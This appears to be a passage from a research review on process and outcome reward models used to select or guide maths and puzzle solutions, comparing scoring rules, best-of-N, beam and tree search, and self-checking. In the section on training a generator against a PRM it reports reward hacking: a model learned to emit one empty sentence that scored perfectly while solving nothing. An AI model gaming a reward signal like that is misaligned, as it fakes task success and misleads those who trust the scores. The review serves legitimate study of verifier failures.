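A PRM's ranking of solutions depends on the rule used to combine its step scores into a single number, and each rule can favour a different kind of bad solution. Cinquin and colleagues compared six rules on 23 sets of maths problems, using a 7-billion-parameter generator and a PRM of the same size, both from the Qwen family. With N = 8, coverage was 79.8% and majority voting scored 71.4%.

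The table shows their results alongside three invented solutions. The first is the faulty six-step fraction solution from the first section, with the same PRM scores. The other two are correct. One has four steps that score 0.95 each, and the other has twenty steps that score 0.97 each.

| Rule | Faulty, 6 steps | Correct, 4 steps | Correct, 20 steps | Accuracy found by Cinquin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
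| Last | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 72.7% |
| Minimum | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 72.2% |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 72.1% |
| Product | 0.002 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 72.0% |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 68.8% |
| Sum | 4.01 | 3.80 | 19.40 | 67.6% |

Ranking by the maximum step score puts the faulty solution first because its opening line, which only names the numerator x, scores 0.99. Almost any solution can contain a safe line like that. Ranking by the sum favours longer solutions, so the faulty solution beats the shorter correct one. Both rules did worse than majority voting.

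The other four rules have less obvious weaknesses:

- The product penalises length, so under heavy search it can favour short solutions that skip necessary work.
- The minimum depends entirely on the most doubtful step, and one false reject can sink a correct solution.
- The average can bury an error. Nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05 average 0.94, which beats a correct solution that scores 0.93 throughout.
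- The last score works only if the PRM carries earlier mistakes forward. A PRM that judges each step separately may give a high score to a valid deduction from a wrong equation.

The differences among these four rules were not statistically significant. The last score beat the product by 0.7 points, and about 0.6 of that came from one exam on which the two rules apparently differed by two problems out of 14. Zhang and colleagues, who built the PRM, found the opposite order on seven test sets with the same generator and N = 8, where the product scored 67.6% and the last score 66.1%.

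Some researchers argue that the best rule for combining step scores depends on how the process reward model (PRM) got its labels. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores makes sense. A PRM trained on rollouts instead estimates the chance of success from each step onward, so its last score already reflects the whole solution. If such a PRM puts the chance of success at 0.5 after each of ten steps, the product is about 0.001, even though the estimate never changed.

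Their results only partly support this argument. They trained two PRMs from the same base model, one on rollout labels and one on human labels. For the PRM trained on rollout labels, the last step's score did best, at 65.4% against 64.3% for the product. For the PRM trained on human labels, the minimum did best, at 65.6% against 64.7% for the last step's score. But for three other PRMs trained on rollouts, the last step's score did no better than the product.

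With only eight candidates, even the best rule in the table left a seven-point gap between accuracy and coverage. A rule's weakness should matter more in larger pools, which are more likely to contain a wrong solution that ranks highly because of it.

### When majority voting does better

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined when reward models help or hurt. They tested an ORM and a PRM with two small generators on the same 500 MATH problems, and sorted the problems by how many of ten samples from the generator were correct. With 32 samples per problem, best-of-N did worse than majority voting on easy problems and better on hard ones.

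This pattern arises partly because the verifier is compared with voting. If nine samples in ten are right, a vote among 32 is almost certain to be right, so a verifier can hardly improve on it. If only one in ten is right, the vote usually fails, and a verifier has much more room to improve on it. The result shows that a reward model can do worse than voting on easy problems, which is a weaker claim than saying it can do worse than a single sample.

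The same pattern appears in Lightman and colleagues' tests on recent US exams, which used 100 samples per question. Their ORM did worse than majority voting on advanced school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics. On harder competition problems, it scored 49.1%, compared with 32.8% for voting. Their PRM beat voting on all four sets of questions, so a good enough verifier can still help when voting already does well.

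Li and colleagues also counted how often adding samples changed the selected answer from right to wrong. These switches became more common as the pool grew, and they happened more often with reward models than with voting. This shows that larger pools contain more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. It doesn't show whether overall accuracy fell, because the count leaves out switches from wrong to right.

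To learn what those solutions had in common, the team took the highest-scoring wrong solution to each problem and counted how many other samples gave the same answer. Usually very few did. The team suggests that reward models learn from a narrow range of solutions and misjudge the unusual ones that appear only in a large pool. But the finding needs a baseline, because if most wrong samples have rare answers anyway, the top-scoring one usually will too.

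Their temperature experiment gives stronger evidence. As they raised the temperature, which makes the generator's samples more varied, best-of-N became less accurate, while coverage and majority voting stayed stable except at the highest settings. Correct solutions were still among the samples, so the decline came from how solutions were selected.

If rare wrong answers cause the problem, counting how often each answer appears should help. The team's method, CRISP, groups solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and uses strong solutions from the leading groups to start new ones. With the PRM and the smaller generator, it reached 76% accuracy on MATH, compared with 61% for ordinary best-of-N. The grouping alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because weighted best-of-N, a standard method that also adds up scores by answer, reached only 60%.

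Majority voting remained hard to beat in larger pools of solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven PRMs on six sets of problems, with 64 sampled solutions per problem. Majority voting averaged 56.3%, and only their own 72-billion-parameter PRM did better, at 59.2%. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 64, was 76.3%.

Their results for N = 8 and N = 64 share three test sets, and comparing them shows how easily other changes can be mistaken for over-optimisation. On Minerva Math, their 7-billion-parameter PRM fell from 42.6% to 33.8% as the pool grew. Voting also fell, from 41.2% to 34.6%, so verifier error is unlikely to be the main cause. On OlympiadBench, the PRM improved from 47.6% to 51.4%, but its lead over voting shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3, so the verifier added less in the wider search.

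### Right answers from faulty steps

All these accuracy figures are based on final answers. Zhang and colleagues had people check the steps of their generator's solutions that reached the right answer. A substantial share of these solutions contained errors, which were more common on harder problems.

Best-of-N is a poor test of whether a PRM can judge steps, because only the final answer is checked. Suppose two of eight solutions reach the right answer, both through bad algebra. A strict PRM gives all eight low scores, so its choice is close to arbitrary. A lenient PRM that overlooks bad algebra when the answer looks right will choose one of the two, which counts as a success.

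The team compared best-of-N with ProcessBench, a benchmark in which the verifier has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. They trained the same base model on three kinds of step label:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
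|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human markers | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 results span only one point, so the order in that column may be partly due to chance. But a 16-point advantage in finding errors brought no visible gain in best-of-8 accuracy.

The tolerance for faulty steps showed in 259 olympiad-level ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. The PRM trained on human labels identified the error in 28% of them, and one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels did so in 1%. The team's final PRMs, which combine rollout and judge labels, reached 56% and 65%.

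Some PRM scores may reflect little more than the final answer. In four of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. In those cases, the minimum score depends on the final step, so the PRM behaves much like an ORM. The team attributes this to developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-N performance. For models trained on rollouts, a simpler explanation is that the scores are forecasts of success, which can stay high while recovery is still possible and then drop when the final answer is wrong.

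The largest PRM and an ORM of the same size scored almost the same at best-of-8, 69.3% and 68.9%. At best-of-64, on a different mix of problems, the ORM led 60.5% to 59.2%. On ProcessBench, the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. Judging steps well therefore matters much more when the argument must be sound than when only the final answer is needed.

### Training a generator to raise its scores

Best-of-N can choose only among solutions the generator writes. Training the generator on the verifier's scores removes that limit, because high-scoring kinds of text become more common with each round of training. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult US maths competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They used the answer key only to track accuracy.

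With a small PRM called Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never rose above 3–4%, about one of the year's 30 problems. With the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step.

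Tiwari and colleagues took the minimum step score as that PRM's score for a solution, so a solution that makes no mathematical claims has no wrong step to lower its score, even though it doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, deleting the question lowered this PRM's score by only 0.07 on average, which suggests that its scores often depend little on whether the steps answer the question.

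Ordinary best-of-N would rarely encounter this flaw. If the untrained generator stopped after such a sentence once in a million attempts, a pool of 1,860 solutions would have about a 0.2% chance of containing an example. But training can make the same sentence the generator's usual answer. The generator was also very weak on these problems, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with one that often solved them.

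The Skywork-trained generator still wrote full solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues could test how much of its higher score came from style. They had a language model reword its solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the generator's average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. That drop is 43% of the gain from training, and the team attributes that share to style. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores a larger Skywork PRM gave them by only 0.02 on average, so the rewording itself probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

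The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained generator's solutions as elaborate but flawed, and a long, wrong derivation keeps its elaborate structure when reworded.

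## Guiding maths solutions with beam and tree search

Beam search and tree search use the verifier while the generator is still writing. This avoids wasting compute on hopeless starts, but a wrong score can stop the generator from writing a correct solution.

### What early pruning can gain

The amount of sampling that search can save grows quickly with the length of the solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and the generator gets each step right half the time, it will write a fully correct solution about once in a million attempts. A search with a perfect verifier can draw eight candidates for each step and keep a correct one, which means writing 160 steps in total, as many as in eight complete solutions. Each round contains a correct candidate 99.6% of the time, so the search gets through all 20 steps 92% of the time.

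In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this advantage for a beam search that ranks partial solutions by the probability the generator assigns them. Known guarantees for best-of-N can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while the main search term in their guarantee grows only polynomially.

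The proof relies on a strong condition, that at every step the correct partial solution beats every rival of the same length by a fixed margin. Without it, He and colleagues construct a case where a beam of width one discards the correct path at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. Sampling noise can also make the search lose the path. For some generators that give the right next token a probability of 1%, ordinary beam search has at least a 50% chance of losing the correct answer, even with 625 samples for each partial solution. Rare wrong tokens that get sampled can crowd out the right one, so the team drops rarely sampled tokens before ranking.

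A trained verifier guiding a search must also rank some viable partial solution high enough to be kept in every round. Joo and Klabjan showed that the risk of failure accumulates with depth.

### A lead that shrinks as the budget grows

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared these methods on the 500 MATH problems from Lightman and colleagues' experiment, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily found wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly. They suspected that the labels transferred badly because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, so they trained a new PRM on rollouts from their own generator.

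A budget of N, up to 256, meant N complete solutions for best-of-N and N parallel candidates for beam search. All the methods chose the final answer by adding up the scores of solutions that reached the same answer. With small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at high budgets it often did worse.

The average hides large differences between problems. The team sorted the problems into fifths by the generator's success rate over 2,048 attempts, then compared best-of-N with a beam search that kept a quarter of its candidates each round:

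- On the easiest two fifths, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- On the next two fifths, beam search was consistently more accurate than best-of-N.
- On the hardest fifth, neither method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues suggest that the verifier already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so stronger selection mainly amplifies the verifier's quirks. On harder problems the generator rarely finds the right path on its own, and guidance helps more than its errors hurt. Choosing the better method for each difficulty level with 16 solutions roughly matched best-of-N with 64. That comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

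Lookahead search, which scores each candidate after a few more steps, generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. One reason is that it considers fewer candidates. With three steps of lookahead, each candidate counts as four, so a budget of 256 covers only 64. Snell and colleagues also argue that lookahead exploits the PRM's errors the most because it is the most powerful way of maximising the PRM's score. Comparing methods at equal budgets cannot separate these two effects.

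The solutions that the search favoured show some of those errors. Some ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others had only one or two steps. One solution evaluates 441 + 2(21)(19) + 361, which equals (21 + 19)², or 1600. It reaches 1600 and then restates it several times, with scores of 0.9 or more. The repetition is harmless here because the answer is right. But empty steps can keep a score high without making progress, as Tiwari and colleagues' one-sentence solutions showed.

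Irrelevant steps could also survive. In a problem about a series that sums to 255/512, one solution includes the remark that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. The remark is irrelevant to the problem and also false, since the expansion is 0.498046875, but the score only fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

The PRM also underrated good work. A correct solution to a geometry problem scored between 0.01 and 0.03 for several steps in a row, then climbed to 0.39 by the end. Best-of-N would have used only the 0.39, because this team scored each solution by its last step. In beam search, the solution had to stay in the beam through those low-scoring steps, and a few overrated candidates could have displaced it.

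### When repeated sampling finds more solutions

In their 2025 study of scaling flaws, Yu and colleagues asked whether guided search produces at least one correct solution more often than independent sampling. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators for GSM8K and MATH. For each generator, they trained an OVM on that generator's solutions and a PRM on the public *Math-Shepherd* labels.

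The comparison matched methods by the number of finished solutions, so a beam search that returned b solutions competed with b independent samples on coverage. The search considered eight candidates for every path it kept, which meant choosing from 8 candidates per round when returning one solution and from 256 when returning 32. It wrote roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions. That extra text weakens the case for beam search, both where it led early on and where it later fell behind.

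On GSM8K, PRM-guided search was more than 20 points ahead with one path, but it was behind at 16 paths and trailed by about 5 points at 32. The reversal was sharper on MATH, where OVM-guided search fell behind at 4 paths and trailed by about 20 points at 32, while PRM-guided search trailed by nearly 30. Generating more candidates per round while keeping eight paths did not help, and sometimes lowered coverage.

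The table shows how far search was ahead of (+) or behind (−) repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage, with DeepSeekMath as the generator. For the last two rows, the team left the tested level out of the training data to see how the methods handled unfamiliar problems.

| MATH level | OVM, 1 path | OVM, 32 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
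| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The OVM's deficit at 32 paths grows steadily with difficulty, while the PRM's levels off after level 3. Easy problems leave less room for a gap, since both methods can solve nearly all of them. Unfamiliar problems increased the OVM's deficit by 6.5 to 8.9 points. The PRM's deficit changed by only 1.3 to 2.3 points, which is at most a few problems in a test set of 500 spread over five levels.

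Yu and colleagues noticed that the *Math-Shepherd* data were noisy and lacked labels for some steps, and they suspect this is why the PRM did worse than the OVM. They did not test larger verifiers or more training data.

### How much of the failure is bad selection?

To find the cause, the team examined every OVM-guided search that failed with eight paths and 64 candidates per round. They traced 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the generator and problem set, to rounds where the OVM eliminated every viable candidate. Most of these rounds started with few viable candidates.

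Those percentages probably overstate how many failures the OVM caused. On MATH, a candidate counted as viable if at least one of 16 rollouts from it reached the right answer. Suppose all 64 candidates in a round are equally poor, and each rollout has a 1% chance of success. At least one candidate will almost certainly count as viable by luck. But whichever eight the search keeps, there is a 28% chance that none of them is viable. The round then counts as a selection failure, even though no ranking could have done better.

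Another experiment gives stronger evidence against the OVM's ranking. Instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates, the team sampled eight with probabilities based on their scores. At the highest temperature tested, a candidate scoring 1 was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0, so the sampling was nearly uniform. It still kept a viable candidate more often than the top-eight rule did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on each of the unfamiliar levels.

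This could happen even if high-scoring candidates were no worse than average, because the test requires only one viable survivor and so rewards variety. If the top eight are slight variations on one idea, a single misjudgement can eliminate every good alternative, whereas eight random candidates are less likely to share a mistake. Joo and Klabjan's maximin search tries to limit this damage by keeping candidates that would still be competitive if the scores were somewhat wrong.

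The trouble appears as early as the first round, before errors can accumulate. As the team raised the number of candidate first steps to 256, the share of problems with at least one viable candidate grew, but the share where the verifier kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

### Lower coverage can still mean better answers

Coverage alone doesn't show whether the one answer a user receives is right. Suppose a generator solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. A pool of 32 independent samples contains a correct solution 81% of the time, but usually only one or two. Suppose a beam search instead ends with 32 near-copies of the same solution, all correct 60% of the time and all wrong otherwise. Its coverage is 21 points lower, but a solution picked at random from its results is correct 60% of the time, compared with 5% for the independent samples. To match that 60% with the independent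 samples, a verifier would have to pick a correct solution from about three quarters of the pools that contain one.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge the distinction, and note that coverage equals accuracy where an exact method can pick out a correct result, as in automatic theorem proving. Their finding applies most directly in those settings. In ordinary maths without an answer key, it shows that guided search loses correct solutions that repeated sampling would have found, but it doesn't show that the user ends up with worse answers.

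This may also explain an apparent conflict with Snell and colleagues. At large budgets, Snell's team found that beam search did worst on easy problems, while Yu's team found the largest losses on hard ones. Snell's team measured the accuracy of the chosen answer. On a hard problem, a wide pool of independent samples may contain a correct solution that best-of-N fails to choose, so search can have lower coverage but higher accuracy. The teams also defined difficulty differently. Snell's team used the generator's success rate, and Yu's team used the benchmark's own levels. With a single path, Yu's team found that search helped most at middle levels, which fits Snell's results much better.

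### Tree search at small budgets

Cinquin and colleagues compared the accuracy of several tree searches with that of best-of-N, using the same 7-billion-parameter generator, PRM and 23 problem sets as in their comparison of scoring rules.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, ranked by last score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, 4 paths | 71.8–71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
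| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |

No tree search beat best-of-N, although they generated considerably more text. The greedy searches did worse by a statistically significant margin, but the shortfalls for beam search and MCTS were not significant. More than tripling the number of candidates in greedy search did not improve its results.

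The team also designed a search that keeps sampling candidates for a step until the expected rise in the PRM's score is smaller than a set penalty for drawing another sample. If the scores were reliable, this would efficiently find the best step. The search reached 70.5% with a constant penalty and 71.4% with one that allowed more exploration early on, both significantly below best-of-N.

Greedy best-first search did far worse than the rest. It always extends the highest-scoring unexpanded partial solution in the tree, so it compares partial solutions of different lengths. A ten-step partial solution has more chances to contain a mistake than an opening step that only restates the problem, so the search may keep returning to openings instead of finishing a promising solution. A variant meant to favour longer partial solutions reached only 48.1%, so length may not be the whole explanation.

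Cinquin and colleagues blame the scores of intermediate steps. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was also lower on most of the problem sets than on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM's training had covered. Their version of MCTS, which uses only the scores of finished solutions, had the best average rank among the tree searches.

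Some of the decline with distance from the end is unavoidable, because an early step does not settle the outcome. Suppose that at some step half of all partial solutions have a 70% chance of success and the other half have a 30% chance. Even a verifier that knew these chances exactly would have a correlation of 0.4 with the final result. The PRM could therefore judge early steps well and still have a correlation of 0.37, but a search that prunes on early scores relies on weaker evidence than best-of-N uses at the end.

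The experiment used one generator, one PRM and small budgets, so it provides little evidence about heavy search. It does show that a tree search can improve results too little to justify its compute, even when the search is too narrow for width to cause problems.

### Searches that kept improving

Chen, Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI-26). As their generation budget grew, MCTS was consistently the most accurate method on maths problems, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N led at first because it is simple and fast, but MCTS overtook it as the time limit increased.

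MCTS has a built-in defence against discarding a good path too early. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the search follows the step with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the step's estimated value, N counts the visits to the partial solution before it, n counts the visits to the step itself, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. A step with an estimated value of 0.9 and 64 visits gets 0.9 + 0.27 = 1.17. A step with a value of 0.2 and only 4 visits gets 0.2 + 1.07 = 1.27, so the search tries it next. If the low value was a mistake, further visits can correct it. This extra exploration doesn't protect against a finished wrong solution that the PRM overrates.

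Better training data may also have helped. Chen and colleagues kept only the step labels where several language models agreed on the location of the error. Best-of-N was more accurate with a PRM trained on this data than with one trained on the same number of examples from PRM800K or *Math-Shepherd*.

This result is less secure than Cinquin and colleagues' comparison. In their discussion, Chen and colleagues rank the methods but don't report the size of the gaps or any test of significance. The training data and test problems also both came from PRM800K, so the test problems may have been unusually similar to what the PRM was trained on. But the study is direct evidence that wider PRM-guided search can still outperform best-of-N.

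Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, tested a search that revises finished solutions instead of pruning unfinished ones. Its guide is a learned value function, which plays the role of an OVM, trained together with the generator. The search works as follows:

1. The generator writes a complete solution.
2. The value function estimates where along it a fresh attempt would bring the largest improvement.
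3. The generator writes a new ending from that point.
4. The search updates its estimates, picks its preferred path through the tree and repeats steps 2 and 3.

The team ran this search on 902 problems from six maths benchmarks, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator and up to 15 new endings per tree. Going from no new endings to 15 raised the accuracy of the preferred solutions by an average of 2.5 points when only the value function guided the search, and by 11.9 points when the answer key guided it too. Both averages increased at every budget tested. The difference between the gains shows how much more the same kind of search can achieve with information about which finished solutions are right.

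When the value function guided the search, the λ-return peaked before the largest budget on two benchmarks, AIME 2025 and Minerva Math. The λ-return blends the final result with the value function's predictions along the way. Because it differs from the accuracy of the chosen answers, the early peaks are only weak evidence of over-optimisation.

Lu and colleagues also prove that, with an exact value function, the expected result of this search never gets worse as the budget grows. They checked this on 32 small artificial trees for which they could calculate every value, and all 1,920 comparisons between neighbouring budgets showed an improvement under both kinds of guidance. The theorem doesn't cover learned value functions, whose errors can misdirect the search or make it select a worse ending.

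When the team compared methods at equal numbers of rollouts, search had a small, stable advantage. They limited each tree to three new endings and took a majority vote among the preferred solutions. With 8 rollouts per problem, this scored 66.5%, compared with 65.5% for a vote among independent samples. With 128 rollouts, the figures were 67.9% and 66.9%. Most of the extra rollouts went into more trees, so search pressure within each tree stayed low, and the vote reduced the influence of any single overrated solution.

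### Stronger generators and better PRMs

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on whether these problems persist with stronger models. They tested generators with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion, mostly at budgets from 4 to 256. They measured the accuracy of the chosen answer on the 500 MATH problems and the 2024 AIME.

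The choice of PRM made a large difference. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator on MATH, search guided by the Skywork or Qwen PRMs kept improving as the budget grew. Search guided by the *Math-Shepherd* PRM or either of two RLHFlow PRMs did worse than majority voting. These weaker PRMs usually worked better with best-of-N, which fits the idea that a bad verifier does more damage when it selects every step. The *Math-Shepherd* labels may therefore explain much of the poor PRM performance that Yu and colleagues found.

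Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was higher with PRMs that judged steps better. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources, by contrast, a large advantage in finding errors brought no visible gain in best-of-8. Step-level search has more to gain from better step judgements because it uses them directly.

The two RLHFlow PRMs also show that a verifier can affect the length of a solution. In a case study, one of them gave high scores to short responses and led the search to a wrong answer. With the other, the generator reached the right answer but used more tokens, and across the experiments it used nearly twice as many for the same budget. The solutions in their training data averaged 237 and 333 tokens respectively. Liu and colleagues suggest that each PRM learned to favour solutions of the lengths in its training data, which could also explain the very short solutions that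 Snell and colleagues found.

The advantage of search over best-of-N shrank as generators got stronger. Small generators did better with search, except on easy problems. For the 72-billion-parameter generator, best-of-N was the best method on easy, medium and hard problems. Liu and colleagues argue that a strong generator doesn't need a verifier to choose its steps. It also has less to gain from any method. On MATH, the smallest Qwen generator scored 47.2% with majority voting and 76.4% with the best strategy the team found for it, while the largest scored 87.2% and 91.8%.

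*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) supports the finding for small generators. With PRM-guided beam search, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen generator roughly matched a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter one on three maths datasets. This comparison does not show that beam search beats best-of-N.

Generators trained to reason at length can still benefit from a PRM. Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions from 63.3% to 83.3% (19 to 25 of 30 problems) on the 2024 AIME. The higher figure is for whichever strategy did best, search or best-of-N, so it doesn't show that guiding individual steps caused the gain.

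Larger reasoning models have done badly with wide beams in a test without a PRM. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) ran beam search with eight open-source models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Accuracy dropped sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam was wider than two, and stayed flat or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. The search ranked partial solutions by the probability the generator assigned them, so it may have favoured predictable text over correct reasoning. The results show that a strong generator can still lose accuracy with a wide beam, but the experiment did not test how the same models would do with a good PRM choosing the steps.

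## Logic puzzles, where the rules can be checked exactly

Unlike a maths solution written in English, a logic puzzle has short, complete rules, so a few lines of code can check every move and every finished solution without an answer key. But the rules determine only which moves are allowed, and a search also requires a way to choose allowed moves that lead to a solution. Many searches use a language model or another trained model to make that choice, and the model can be wrong.

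### Legal moves and dead ends

In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, opening with 13 − 9 = 4 can lead to a solution, but opening with 13 + 10 = 23 can't. The second opening leaves 4, 9 and 23, and the player must combine two of those, then combine the result with the third.

| Number kept for last | Results that would make 24 with it | Results the other two numbers can give |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1, −1, 47, 552, 24/23, 23/24 | 13, 5, −5, 36, 4/9, 9/4 |
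| 9 | 15, −15, 33, 216, 8/3, 3/8 | 27, 19, −19, 92, 4/23, 23/4 |
| 4 | 20, −20, 28, 96, 6, 1/6 | 32, 14, −14, 207, 9/23, 23/9 |

No row has a value in both columns. A rule checker would reject a move that used the 10 twice, but it could reject 13 + 10 only by trying every possible continuation, which is how the table was made.

With three numbers left, that takes at most 108 calculations. Larger puzzles have far too many continuations to list, though specialised solvers can rule out large groups of them at once. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, solved 98% of three million Sudoku puzzles with a program that combines trial and error with seven common human strategies. Anyone who only wanted solutions would use such a program instead of a language model, but the puzzles are useful for research because researchers can use exact solutions to find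 a learned guide's mistakes.

### A language model as the guide

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to propose moves in the Game of 24 and to judge the resulting positions. At each of the three steps, GPT-4 suggested several equations. It then estimated whether the numbers left by each one could reach 24, rating them "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the search kept the five best positions. The prompt encouraged quick trials and common sense. For example, 5, 5 and 14 are "sure" because they add up to 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small.

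The team tested the method on 100 relatively hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 4% |
| Majority vote among 100 answers | 9% |
| At least one of 100 answers correct | 49% |
| Guided search, beam width 1 | 45% |
| Guided search, beam width 5 | 74% |

The wider search solved more games than a perfect selector could have solved by choosing from 100 independent answers, probably mainly because about 60% of those answers had already failed after their first equation. By rating the remaining numbers, the search could drop such openings before building on them.

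This is still a small search, because four numbers allow at most 36 first moves and an overrated position can displace a good one in only three rounds. A much wider beam would keep nearly every position that GPT-4 proposed, so the model's ratings would hardly matter. The result shows that imperfect ratings can help a narrow search, but not how well they would work in a game with millions of positions.

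### Replacing the model's own checks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 check its own finished answers, then gave the job to exact programs. They used 100 problems from each of four tasks:

- **Game of 24:** the same hard games that Yao and colleagues used.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match.
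- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve the same kind of planning problem with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

GPT-4 wrote an answer and then judged it in a separate prompt. If it rejected the answer, it wrote a criticism and tried again with the history of earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a sound checker replaced GPT-4 as judge and reported only that an answer was wrong. In a third version, GPT-4 received the original question each time, without history or criticism, until the sound checker accepted an answer.

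| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Sound checker, with history | Sound checker, 15 fresh attempts | Sound checker, 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 14% |

GPT-4's judgements made the results worse on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, this was mainly because it rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans, so the loop discarded almost every right answer and went on to worse ones. It rarely accepted a wrong answer in either task. In ordinary Blocksworld, where self-checking helped, it rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones.

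The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. GPT-4 rejected 21% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones. If the games were equally hard and every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, about 29% of the accepted answers would be correct, but self-checking solved only 3% of the games. GPT-4's criticisms may have made its later attempts worse than fresh ones. It may also have accepted more than 10% of wrong answers on the hard games, because the error rates come from a test that included many easier ones.

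Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having many guesses and a sound checker, and that detailed feedback adds little. Blocksworld is the one large exception in their own results. Naming the first error in each failed plan raised accuracy there from 60% to 87%, but changed it by no more than two points on the other three tasks.

GPT-4's error rates say little about current models, but with a sound checker more fresh attempts can only help, whatever the generator.

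A tree search also needs scores for unfinished work, and they may have to be very accurate. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) tested this on database queries and school maths instead of puzzles. It simulated verifiers of different accuracy by inverting an exact score at random. Tree search did worse than ranking five finished programs when the verifier was at most 80% accurate, and did better only once accuracy reached about 90%.

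Even an exact score did not always guide the search well. The team examined 25 database queries that tree search got wrong but a simpler method of repeated correction got right. In 12 of them, the search had picked the wrong partial program from several with equal scores. This can happen early on, because every possible step scores zero until at least one trial completion is correct.

### Choosing an answer as the puzzles grow

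*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) measured how much imperfect selection reduces accuracy on puzzles of different sizes. Each puzzle asks the solver to match people, drinks, hobbies and other attributes to a row of houses. A clue might be that Arnold is not in the first house, or that Eric drinks milk. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, which is 216 for a three-by-three puzzle and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for a six-by-six one.

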